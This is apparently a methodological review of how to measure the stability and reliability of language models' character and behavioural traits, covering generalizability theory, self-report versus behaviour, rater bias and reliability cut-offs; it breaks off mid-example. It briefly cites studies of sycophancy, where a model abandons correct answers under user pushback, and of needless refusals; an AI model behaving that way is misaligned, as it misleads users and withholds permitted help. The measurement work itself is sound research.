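Hung did the project alone in a short research sprint and made all the main calls in 102 minutes. The excluded models were Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which is built on Llama's weights. Hermes often hit the response length limit. Claude refused 18.4% of the scored requests, and every usable exchange rate it gave was zero. The results therefore describe models that answered in the required format.

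Before the analysis, Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same mean and spread, because the instruments use different units. This removes differences in overall level between models, so a model that objects strongly to everything looks the same as one that objects mildly, provided they rank the outcomes alike. A score for a trait such as caution is meant to measure that overall level, so 0.348 doesn't indicate how reliable such a score would be.

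Rescaling can also magnify trivial differences. Gemini, which stayed in the analysis, gave an exchange rate of exactly zero 96% of the time, so its few other answers determined its whole rescaled profile on that instrument. This can't explain the main result, which remained when the exchange-rate instrument was left out.

The most serious doubt is whether the five instruments measure the same thing. Averaged over models, the rankings from the direct choice and the predicted choice correlated at 0.99, and those from the numbered and verbal ramps at 0.86. But the direct choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numbered ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal ramp. Hung warns that the negative correlation could come from an error in the direction of the verbal scale, part of which Hung had to write for the study.

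A ramp tests how much of a downside a model will accept for points, and a direct choice tests which of two situations it picks. A person could reasonably give different rankings on the two. If the instruments measure different tendencies, the average over 38 of them would be dependable but hard to interpret. The calculation assumes that new instruments are as varied as the first five, so 38 near-copies of the direct choice would not be enough.

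### Where the error lies in other tasks

Agreement between repeats of the same prompt usually overstates how reliable a score is. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated data in which three models rate 120 requests written by language learners, using four wordings of the instructions. The ratings are meant to measure the requests, so differences between the models count as error. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed at 0.93, but G was 0.74 and Φ 0.67 once other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable. Using five runs instead of one raised G to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. The same arithmetic applies to character scores, but the simulated variance components are not evidence about any real model.

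How much wording matters varies greatly between tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times. The last two rows below are calculated from the published shares.

| | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
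| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| G, one prompt and one run | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Φ, one prompt and one run | 0.41 | 0.51 |

For originality, Φ is much lower than G because some prompts made almost every model more original. These prompts added instructions instead of paraphrasing the original. One told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Minor rewordings and spelling mistakes barely changed the scores. The 36.4% therefore measures how well instructions can steer a model, and a study of character should treat such instructions as a change of persona or context.

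Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that wording contributed 2.7% of the variance in average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Most of the variance came from the choice of questions. The 2.7% excludes a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Marking those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%, which shows that one defective wording can dominate an analysis.

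Researchers can't infer from the 2.7% or the 36.4% what to expect from a personality questionnaire. Many personality items lack the kind of correct answer that keeps a model's responses to a knowledge question steady when the wording changes. In Huang and colleagues' data, changes to the prompt made models hard to tell apart.

Messing's analysis of safety ratings is more relevant when one model judges another's free-text answers. Differences in strictness between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%. Collecting more responses doesn't reduce the error from differences in strictness. In a separate test on votes between pairs of chatbots, 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. They did better with 100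 comparisons, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate.

Adding more questions of the same kind also improves dependability only up to a limit. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed leaderboards that rank models on multi-step tasks such as programming and web browsing. The models work through a scaffold, software that gives them tools and carries out their actions. Across nine benchmarks, G ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Most benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and even unlimited tasks would have raised the models' G by less than 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected G from about 0.44 to 0.75.

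These are tests of ability, so the particular values may not apply to character. The ceiling still applies, because adding a hundred items to one questionnaire can't show whether a second questionnaire would rank the models in the same order.

The closest comparison to character comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, both directly and through three scaffolds. For a single safety score averaged over everything, G was 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide largely because only five models had complete data. With 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected G was only 0.51.

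The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest variance component, at 59% of the total. It counts as error in a single safety score, but the similar model-by-outcome component is the signal in Hung's profiles. A model can be both reliably unbiased and reliably sycophantic, so the low G is a reason not to average different tendencies into one number, but it doesn't show that any one of them is unstable.

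### From a pilot to a budget

The components vary widely between tasks, so researchers must estimate them for the questionnaire and models they are using. A small pilot is enough to start. Every model should answer the same set of questions in several wordings, with each combination repeated at least twice to separate sampling noise from the interaction between model, question and wording. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, with two experts checking that they mean the same thing.

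Suppose a pilot of a caution questionnaire gives these invented components: 0.10 between models, 0.30 for model × question, 0.04 for model × wording, 0.10 for the three-way interaction and 0.20 between runs. The wordings are versions of the instructions, so they are crossed with the questions. With q questions, w wordings and r runs,

G = 0.10 / [0.10 + 0.30/q + 0.04/w + 0.10/(q × w) + 0.20/(q × w × r)]

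The researcher can afford 60 answers from each model.

| Questions | Wordings | Runs | Largest remaining error | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | Questions, 0.300 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | Wordings, 0.040 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | Wordings, 0.040 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | Questions, 0.030 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | Questions, 0.015 | 0.75 |

The researcher should use the available answers to reduce the largest error that remains after averaging, which isn't always from the largest component. Wording has the smallest component here, but with ten questions and only one wording, it is the main source of error. Repeats are the least useful addition in this example, because new questions and wordings also average out sampling noise. To reach 0.80, the researcher could use 30 questions, four wordings and one run of each, which gives 0.82 with 120 answers per model.

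Messing tested this approach on MMLU, using the known answers as a check. The plan, based on a pilot, was to add questions until they ran out and then add wordings. Asking every question three times with one wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan did with the same number of calls.

A pilot with few models is more useful for deciding where to spend the budget than for predicting the final value of G, as the wide intervals for Hung's and Gringras's coefficients show. Researchers should therefore recalculate G from the full study and report that value with an interval, instead of reporting the pilot's projection as a result.

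If the target still can't be reached, the researcher can narrow the claim. Fixing the wording in the 60-question design moves the 0.04 from error to signal and raises G from 0.67 to 0.93, but the score then describes only how cautious the models are under that one set of instructions.

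## Do the same measures work on what a model does?

A model can describe itself the same way every time without the description being true. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each subject in the MMLU knowledge test. It answered 0% for every subject, but it did sometimes give way, and more often in some subjects than in others. Because its answer never varied, it gave no information about where the model would give way.

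The study compared such predictions with measured behaviour on nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. The average correlation was 0.04. When the predictions were split into halves, the two halves were consistent with each other, so noise in the answers doesn't explain the result. Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was about the same (0.28) when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general". Their answers seem to come from a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

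### A questionnaire about things models do

Such gaps may exist because many questionnaires cover human traits. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about model behaviors, such as adding disclaimers or declining ambiguous requests. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times at temperature 1, in a fresh conversation each time. Factor analysis of the 240 agree-or-disagree statements produced five scales with 100 items in total: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

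The scales have excellent reliability by the usual standards. Their alphas range from 0.930 to 0.974, and the models' scores from the first 15 runs correlate with those from the last 15 at 0.965 or more.

To test whether the scores matched behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and had 151 people rate 300 of the 2,500 responses. Across the five scales, the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at an average of only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it the most guarded, or nearly the most guarded.

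Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. Even there, self-description barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The human ratings were noisy, with reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62 for the models' averages. Correcting for this noise still leaves four of the five correlations between −0.18 and 0.26. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings and a correlation of −0.14, but with 25 models the interval runs from −0.49 to 0.16, so a weak positive link is still possible.

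### Why the coefficients came out so high

Contreras calculated alpha from each model's average answer to each item, which removes most of the sampling noise. Suppose answers to an item have a variance of 0.15 from the trait, 0.15 from the item itself and 0.30 from sampling. In a single run, two items correlate at 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, and ten items have an alpha of 0.77. Averaging 30 runs cuts the sampling variance to 0.01, so the correlation rises to 0.48 and alpha to 0.90, even though the models haven't become any more consistent.

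Averaging also raises the correlation between sets of runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.965 between two averages of 15 runs implies a reliability of about 0.65 for a single run. All 30 runs used the same wording, so neither figure measures how much a paraphrase would change the results.

Contreras also reports alphas for each model separately, treating the model's 30 runs as the respondents. Most are near zero and many are negative. Contreras attributes this to models being nearly deterministic, but alphas calculated this way are close to zero no matter how stable a model is.

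Another reason is that factor analysis selected the items because they rose and fell together across these 25 models. Contreras recalculated alpha on the 15 runs not used for selection and got nearly the same values. This rules out overfitting to sampling noise, but not to the 25 models, because those runs used the same ones.

The scoring may matter most, because agreement always counts in the same direction within each scale. About half of the original statements were reverse-keyed for the dimension they were written for, but the final scales follow the factor analysis instead. Agreeing with "I state things plainly without qualifying language" raises a model's boldness score, and so does agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ, which is nearly the opposite. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias can produce high alphas on scales like these. Most of the five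 scales correlate only weakly with one another, so a single habit of agreeing can't explain them all, but the high alphas are still poor evidence that the models have five consistent traits.

### Turning actions into scores

Researchers can score what models do instead of relying on how models describe themselves. They choose something countable, such as the share of steps in which a model states a plan, and calculate it for each record of a model at work. The same reliability formulas then apply, with records in place of repeated answers. But the scores also vary because the records usually come from different tasks and because a person or another model often has to judge what happened in them.

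In the largest study of this kind, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 345,667 records of agents (models that use tools to work through a task in steps) from 21 public benchmarks. The records also differ in harness, another word for scaffold.

The analysis covers 27,803 of these records, or 8%, from 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task. The largest reduction came from limiting each combination of model, task and harness to 30 records. Just over half of the final sample comes from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a computer's command line. Its tasks fall into six of the 12 categories, so comparing "science" with "security" may partly mean comparing two sets of command-line tasks.

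Zhao and colleagues calculated 318 features for each record. For 211 of them, they had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label each step with behaviours such as planning, reasoning or executing, then computed frequencies and sequences from the labels. The other 107 came from LIWC-22, a program that mostly counts words in categories such as pronouns or politeness.

They then adjusted each feature for task and harness with a mixed-effects model:

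feature value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

Suppose model A states a plan in 50% of its steps and model B in 35%, but A ran in a harness with instructions to plan. If other models that ran in both harnesses stated plans 20 percentage points more often in A's, the adjustment lowers A to 30%, below B's 35%. The equation has to include the model effect because the estimated effect of a harness used mainly with one model would otherwise include that model's habits.

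The adjustment removes only the shifts that all models share, so any interaction between model and harness stays in the data.

### Three filters and six factors

Each feature then had to pass three tests.

| Filter | What it compares | Cut-off | Features left out of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | Averages from two random halves of each model's records on a task | 0.7 | 179 |
| Cross-task correlation | The same models' averages on two kinds of task, averaged over all pairs of tasks | 0.3 | 118 |
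| Intraclass correlation | Differences between models and differences between one model's records | 0.10 | 79 |

The first filter is easier to pass than it looks because it applies to averages. If a model has 30 records on a task, a reliability of 0.7 for their average corresponds to only 0.07 for a single record. The third filter applies to single records, where the surviving features have modest reliabilities, from 0.10 to 0.49. The median for the 31 based on labelled steps is 0.16, so about 84% of the variance lies between records of the same model. An average over 30 records would have a reliability of about 0.85, but a user who watches one task sees only one record.

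Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six factors. The first two come from the labelled steps and the other four from the word counts.

| Factor | A high-scoring model | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
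| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6 27B |
| Energetic | Narrates its work in the first person, with positive interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Some of the names promise more than the features measure. A model can say "please" often and still be irresponsible with a user's files.

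The factors barely correlated with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, and extraversion correlated with the energetic factor at only 0.07. The published p-values imply that the comparison included about 64 models. With that many models, the average absolute correlation would be about 0.10 by chance even if the factors and the self-reports were unrelated.

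However, noise and poor matching could hide a real link. If the questionnaire scores had a reliability of 0.30 and the factors 0.80, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.15, which is too small to detect with 64 models. The matching may be poor because saying "Great, I can see" is a narrow form of extraversion.

### Are these stable traits?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models carry stable behavioural traits that hold across tasks and harnesses. But they selected the features for stability, so the ones they kept can't show how stable behaviour is in general. Three quarters of the candidate features failed. Among features based on labelled steps, 31 of 211 passed (15%), compared with 48 of 107 word-based features (45%). Even these rates reflect the choice of candidates more than the models, because many features overlap. For example, planning early, midway and late in a task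 count as three separate features.

Selection also inflates the estimated correlations of the features that pass. Suppose 100 features each have a true cross-task correlation of 0.25, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.10. About 31 would pass the 0.3 cut-off by luck, and their estimates would average 0.36. To avoid this, researchers can select features on some tasks and measure their stability on others.

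In a similar-sounding check in the appendix, Zhao and colleagues left out each kind of task in turn, repeated the analysis on the other 11, and compared the results with those from all 12. On average, the selected features overlapped by 87% for the labelled steps and 94% for the word counts. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared every time, while the absolutist factor was the least stable and once had no counterpart.

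This shows that no single task produced the main results. The researchers never scored the models on the task they had left out, so it doesn't show that the factors predict behaviour on a new task. The two analyses in each comparison also share most of their data. None of the filters compares a model's scores between harnesses, so only the adjustment supports the claim about harnesses.

The published scores seem to include an accidental retest. Claude Opus 4.5 is listed twice, with and without a date in its name, apparently because the researchers didn't merge the two labels. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors, which is fairly close given how much models vary, but on the absolutist factor one scores 2.38 and the other −0.66. This is only one pair, and the records may come from different tasks and harnesses, but a stable trait should score similarly despite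 those differences.

The intraclass correlation also depends on which models are sampled. The sample runs from GPT-4o to Kimi K3, and newer models score much lower on the responsible factor (a correlation of −0.68 with release date). Differences between generations raise the intraclass correlation, so the same features might separate today's models less well.

### When the rater is part of the measurement

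A rater can lower measured stability by labelling the same behaviour differently on different occasions (random error), or raise it by consistently favouring some models' style (constant error). In this invented example, the rater's preferences are unrelated to the behaviour the score is meant to measure.

| | Careful rater | Erratic rater | Rater with a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between models, from behaviour | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
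| Variance between models, from the rater's preference | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Variance between runs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Random rating error | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Measured reliability | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Share of variance from behaviour | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The rater with a preference has the highest reliability but gives the worst measurements. Averaging several ratings of each response would reduce the erratic rater's errors but not the effect of the other rater's preference.

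Contreras found a likely case of constant error. Three AI judges rated whether responses gave more information than the user had asked for. Their average ratings of the 25 models correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. If a model's responses are always long, such judges will call it verbose every time, even when the user wanted the detail. The judges agreed fairly well with one another on verbosity, so agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared preference. The AI judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated with the models' self-descriptions at 0.53, compared with 0.18 for the human ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought the responsiveness scale worked.

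Zhao and colleagues checked the labels only once, by comparing GPT-OSS-120B's labels with one person's on 56 steps from eight records. Cohen's kappa was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. Planning and reasoning are the labels behind the planful and deliberate factors, and the model applied both about twice as often as the person did.

With about 12,000 labelled steps per model, random mistakes would nearly cancel out, so features based on such doubtful labels can still have split-half reliabilities above 0.9. Consistent mistakes would still bias the scores. If the labeller counts "let me look at the file" as planning, a model that often uses that phrase will seem planful on every task. Missing text could have the same effect. Some developers hide their models' reasoning, which leaves less planning to label and may contribute to the low planful scores of most OpenAI models.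 Such a difference would pass all three filters.

The word counts have no such rater, since LIWC-22 always gives the same text the same score.

### Tests on new tasks

In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether behaviour carries over. They defined 23 ways agents differ on everyday tasks, such as whether they ask the user questions before answering. They then ran eight models three times on each of 17 new tasks and trained a program to tell two models apart using labels for these differences. On a task it hadn't seen, the program picked the right model 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

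The individual differences were small, though. Two runs of the same model on the same task received the same label only about 11 percentage points more often than runs of different models. The program succeeds by combining many weak signs, so a model can be recognisable even if each of its habits is unreliable.

In a larger test with 18 models and 86 tasks, profiles built from separate sets of tasks still identified the models. The judge wasn't shown which model had produced each record, and its labels agreed well with those of three people (kappa 0.83), although on only 17 records. Hiding the names removes one source of bias, but a preference for a recognisable style could still affect the labels. All the models used the same tools and instructions, so the result doesn't extend to other harnesses. Self-reports matched a model's most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 measures.

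Changing the kind of request can alter a profile more. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared how nine models behaved when making their own decisions, giving advice and carrying out tasks. Correlations between a model's profiles in different settings averaged 0.76 but ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. Some of that similarity may be common to all models.

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) matched behaviour to human traits more carefully. They designed 11 short decision tasks and kept only versions on which people's behaviour correlated with their own questionnaire answers. In one task, which measures aesthetic interest, respondents say how much extra they would pay for an artistic version of a plain water cup. They then calculated the average squared difference between self-reported and behavioural scores across the Big Five traits. This gap was 0.445 for people and larger for 11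 of 14 models, reaching 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5.

This is independent evidence of a gap between self-description and behaviour, but the comparison favours people because the researchers revised the tasks until they worked for people and converted the behavioural scores to match the distribution of human questionnaire scores. We can also learn little about stability from the results, because each model completed only three runs at temperature 0. A model with no tendencies could do well on this measure. Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest gap, 0.189, and its scores were mostly near the midpoint on both tests.

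Another experiment put the questionnaire and the decisions in the same conversation. The average gap across seven models fell from 0.890 to 0.419, mostly because of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5. Yang and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers may have primed the decisions or revealed what the test was about. In either case, agreement between a model's answers and its decisions in one conversation may disappear in the next, so researchers who want to measure a lasting tendency have to test the two in separate conversations.

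## What result would justify calling a character stable?

Someone has to decide whether a result, such as a reliability of 0.84 or a shift of 0.2 points between contexts, is good enough to call a character stable. Most researchers borrow a cut-off from psychology or medicine, but these cut-offs were proposed for particular uses that didn't include describing a language model.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

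Researchers usually cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally for the rule that a reliability of 0.70 is acceptable. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) reports that, in the passage they cite, the acceptable level depends on what the measure is used for.

| Use of the scores | Reliability Nunnally asked for |
|---|---|
| Early research, to save time and effort | 0.70 |
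| Basic research on correlations and group averages | 0.80 |
| Important decisions that depend on one person's score | At least 0.90, preferably 0.95 |

Nunnally found it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted" in the last case. Even with a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is √(1 − 0.90), or about 0.32, times the standard deviation of the scores.

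Later papers have often applied Nunnally's 0.70 threshold outside the early research it was meant for. In 11 journals from 2000 to 2004, Lance and colleagues found 40 articles that cited Nunnally for the threshold. Four concerned early research or the development of a new scale. Another 26 were ordinary basic or applied research, for which Nunnally recommended at least 0.80, and eight reported reliabilities below 0.70. Nunnally's passage also doesn't mention Cronbach's alpha or any other way of estimating reliability.

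The same thing has happened in research on AI. Hung treats 0.80 as the convention for decisions about individual cases and 0.70 as the convention for research, each 0.10 below Nunnally's figure. Human oversight, the most dependable of the 15 outcomes in Hung's study, scored 0.894, just short of Nunnally's 0.90 minimum for individual decisions. Zhao and colleagues cite Nunnally for 0.70 as the conventional minimum. Their study of agents is arguably early research, so 0.70 may suit it, but Nunnally didn't propose that figure as a general minimum.

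Two sets of labels are common for the intraclass correlation (ICC). One appears in a 1981 paper by Cicchetti and S. S. Sparrow and in Cicchetti's *Guidelines, Criteria, and Rules of Thumb for Evaluating Normed and Standardized Assessment* (1994), a guide for clinicians choosing a psychological test. *Choice of Agreement Statistics* (Cicchetti, 2017) restates it. The other comes from *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016).

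| ICC | Cicchetti | Koo and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | Fair | Poor |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | Fair | Moderate |
| 0.60 to 0.74 | Good | Moderate |
| 0.75 to 0.89 | Excellent | Good |
| 0.90 and above | Excellent | Excellent |

Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied subjects and three raters, and they apply their labels to the 95% confidence interval instead of the estimate. The earlier example of four models and three wordings had a consistency ICC of 0.92, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.99. That result is "excellent" on Cicchetti's scale but "moderate to excellent" on Koo and Li's, a range too wide to be very informative. Koo and Li also state that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability.

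Other researchers often overlook these details when they use the labels. *Annual noise exposure among Malaysian young adults*, a 2026 survey, applies Koo and Li's labels to a retest of only 20 volunteers. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a 2021 paper on recordings of emotional speech, attributes Cicchetti's labels to Koo and Li.

### Why the numbers don't transfer to language models

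All these cut-offs come from research on people, who usually take a test only once or twice. A researcher can run a model as often as the budget allows. If a single run has a reliability of 0.30, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of runs whose average has a reliability of 0.90:

k = 0.90 × (1 − 0.30) / [0.30 × (1 − 0.90)] = 21

If models differ repeatably on a score, averaging enough runs can therefore raise its reliability to 0.90, but the reliability is still 0.30 for a user who talks to the model once.

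Subjects are scarce in studies of models. Hung's main analysis covered five models, and even a study with 30 may draw them from a handful of developers, so they aren't 30 unrelated subjects.

Nunnally's figures also reflect how much depends on a person's exact score. Researchers know much less about the consequences of an error in a model's trait score. In several studies, models' self-descriptions barely predicted their behaviour, so a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.95 could still be useless for deciding where to deploy a model.

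### How much does a reliability of 0.80 tell you?

Suppose models' observed caution scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The SEM is 0.5 × √0.20 = 0.224. The smallest reliable difference between two models, meaning the gap that noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time, is

1.96 × √2 × 0.224 = 0.62

This is larger than the standard deviation between models. If the scores are roughly normal, two models picked at random differ by 0.56 on average, and only 38% of pairs differ by more than 0.62. The table gives the same calculation for other reliabilities, with the observed standard deviation still 0.5.

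| Reliability | SEM | Smallest reliable difference | Pairs of models that differ by more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 84% |

Claiming that one particular model is more cautious than another requires a value far above 0.80, unless the two differ greatly in caution.

A reliability of 0.80 can still be useful. A buyer choosing between two models doesn't need 95% confidence if either mistake would be equally bad. If the scores differ by 0.3, which is well below the smallest reliable difference, there is about an 80% chance that the higher-scoring model really is more cautious.

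### Are models as stable as people?

Comparing models with people avoids an arbitrary number. The difficulty is finding a human figure that measures the same thing.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) published one that looks suitable in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each written in a different community. GPT-4o then answered questionnaires on 26 traits, values and attitudes as if it were the author of each post, working from a summary of the post's features. These features came either from word lists or from patterns GPT-4o had picked out. The average ICC was 0.26 with the word lists and 0.28 with GPT-4o's patterns. Harry and colleagues concluded that 26% to 28% of the variance reflects stable differences between people and the rest reflects context.

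If that were right, a model with an ICC of 0.30 across contexts would be more stable than a person. But the remaining 72% to 74% also contains measurement error, which seems to be large. When both methods scored the same trait in the same posts, their scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues point out that a post's whole profile of 26 scores correlated at 0.71 between methods. However, the published formula uses unstandardised scores, so this correlation could be high simply because some scales get higher numbers than others in every post.

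Even the 26% may be mostly noise. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their between-person variance includes sampling error and call 26% a likely upper bound. With only three posts each, this matters a great deal. If people had no stable traits at all, their three-post averages would still have a third of the variance of single posts, and an uncorrected estimate would be

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

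If the published figures contain all of this error, removing it leaves a stable share of only about 2% to 5%. Harry and colleagues argue that pure noise would have made the 26 values differ more, but with 1,667 users, chance would typically move each value by only about 0.01. They also say they used a one-way ICC, whose standard formula removes the error, so it is unclear how much the figures need correcting. Posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement, as predicted, so the scores do reflect something about context, but that doesn't make the 26% a good estimate of how stable people are.

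Human figures also vary widely with the unit of measurement, so "as stable as a person" could mean 0.3 or 0.9. Harry and colleagues cite research by the psychologist William Fleeson in which ICCs for people's behaviour at single moments were typically 0.20 to 0.40, whereas the questionnaire scores described earlier correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 over two weeks.

Zhao and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.3 for correlations between tasks because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed 0.30. But they correlated averages over many records for each model, and averaging raises correlations. A model could therefore pass while being much less consistent across tasks than a person is across situations.

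A fair comparison would require people and models to answer the same questions in the same contexts, the same number of times. Even then, being as stable as people may not be enough, because an update that makes a model careless affects everyone who uses it, many more people than a nurse affects by being careless on one ward for an afternoon.

### Better than chance, or recognisable

Another option is to check that the result is more extreme than a simulated null would produce, as Hung did for differences between instruments. This guards against mistaking noise for character, but with enough data even a very unstable trait can pass. With 50 models and 30 runs of each, a trait with a true ICC of 0.02 would pass more than three times in four, even though 98% of the variance would be between runs of the same model.

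Recognising a model from its answers or actions, as programs did in two studies described earlier, is a weak test of whether any particular trait is stable. Suppose two models differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 100 independent features. A program would identify the right model only 56% of the time from one feature, but 93% of the time from all 100. If caution is one of those features, it could change completely with little effect on the program's accuracy. Two equally cautious models from one developer could also be hard to tell apart even if both are stable.

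### Showing that a change is small

A small or noisy study will rarely show a significant change in a model's score between two conditions, even if the model's character is unstable. Researchers often treat the lack of a significant change as evidence of stability, but by that standard, weaker studies would make characters look more stable.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the size below which a change would be too small to matter. The model passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin:

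−margin < change ± 1.645 × standard error < +margin

(The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, at the 5% level.)

Suppose a model's caution differs by 0.10 points between two contexts, runs within a context have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the margin is 0.3.

| Runs per context | 90% interval for the change | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within 0.3? |
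|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.21 to 0.41 | No | No |
| 100 | −0.04 to 0.24 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.06 to 0.14 | Yes | Yes |

The researcher can't tell from 20 runs whether the model changed, but can conclude from 1,000 runs that it almost certainly did, though by too little to matter.

If the claim covers several contexts, every pair of contexts has to pass the test. The standard error also has to include the variation between wordings, or the result will apply only to one way of describing each context.

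Unlike a reliability coefficient, an equivalence test works for a single model and doesn't depend on how much other models differ. Its weakness is that a researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the data can make almost any model pass.

### Where the margin comes from

The best way to set a margin is to base it on the decision that depends on the score. Suppose a hospital only uses models that average at least 3.5 for caution. A model that averaged 4.1 in testing can fall by 0.6 and still qualify, while one that averaged 3.6 can fall by only 0.1. If the hospital doesn't mind a rise, the margin needs only a lower limit.

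A margin can also be based on behaviour. If each extra point of caution lowers the rate of unsafe advice by 2 percentage points, and the hospital can tolerate an increase of half a percentage point, the margin is 0.25 points on the caution score. This calculation requires evidence linking the score to the behaviour, which most personality questionnaires lack. If the hospital can count unsafe answers directly, it should set the margin on those and ignore the caution score.

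A developer can't do this for every customer because it doesn't know all the decisions that depend on its model, but it can publish the intervals so that customers can compare them with their own margins.

### Why a stable average says little about rare behaviour

Suppose a model gets a caution score of 5 in every conversation. After an update, it still scores 5 in 99% of conversations but scores 1 in the rest. Its average falls from 5.00 to 4.96, which is well within a margin of 0.3. An occasional lapse may not matter for a trait such as warmth, but for a model that advises on drug doses, the 1% of conversations with low caution scores may be the only ones that matter.

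The researcher therefore has to count the rare behaviour itself. If it has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 trials without an occurrence, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million conversations. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an occurrence.

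The trials also have to be independent. If the researcher runs 30 prompts ten times each, and the prompt determines whether the model misbehaves, there are effectively only 30 trials, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. Running one prompt 300 times at temperature 0 provides little more evidence than running it once.

The limit applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose 2% of real conversations are in a language the researcher didn't test, and the model gives dangerous advice in half of those. The overall rate is 1%, but no number of trials in the tested languages would reveal it.

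### One model, ten criteria

In this invented example, a researcher gives 40 models a caution test five times each, using the same wording. Raters score the answers from 1 to 5. Single-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across models, and the SEM is 0.15.

The researcher then tests one of the models, K, in three contexts, with 20 wordings per context and five runs per wording. K averages 4.2 for homework help, 4.3 for medical questions and 3.8 for legal questions. A rival model averages 4.0 in each. In 300 further conversations on different medical questions, K never gives dangerous advice.

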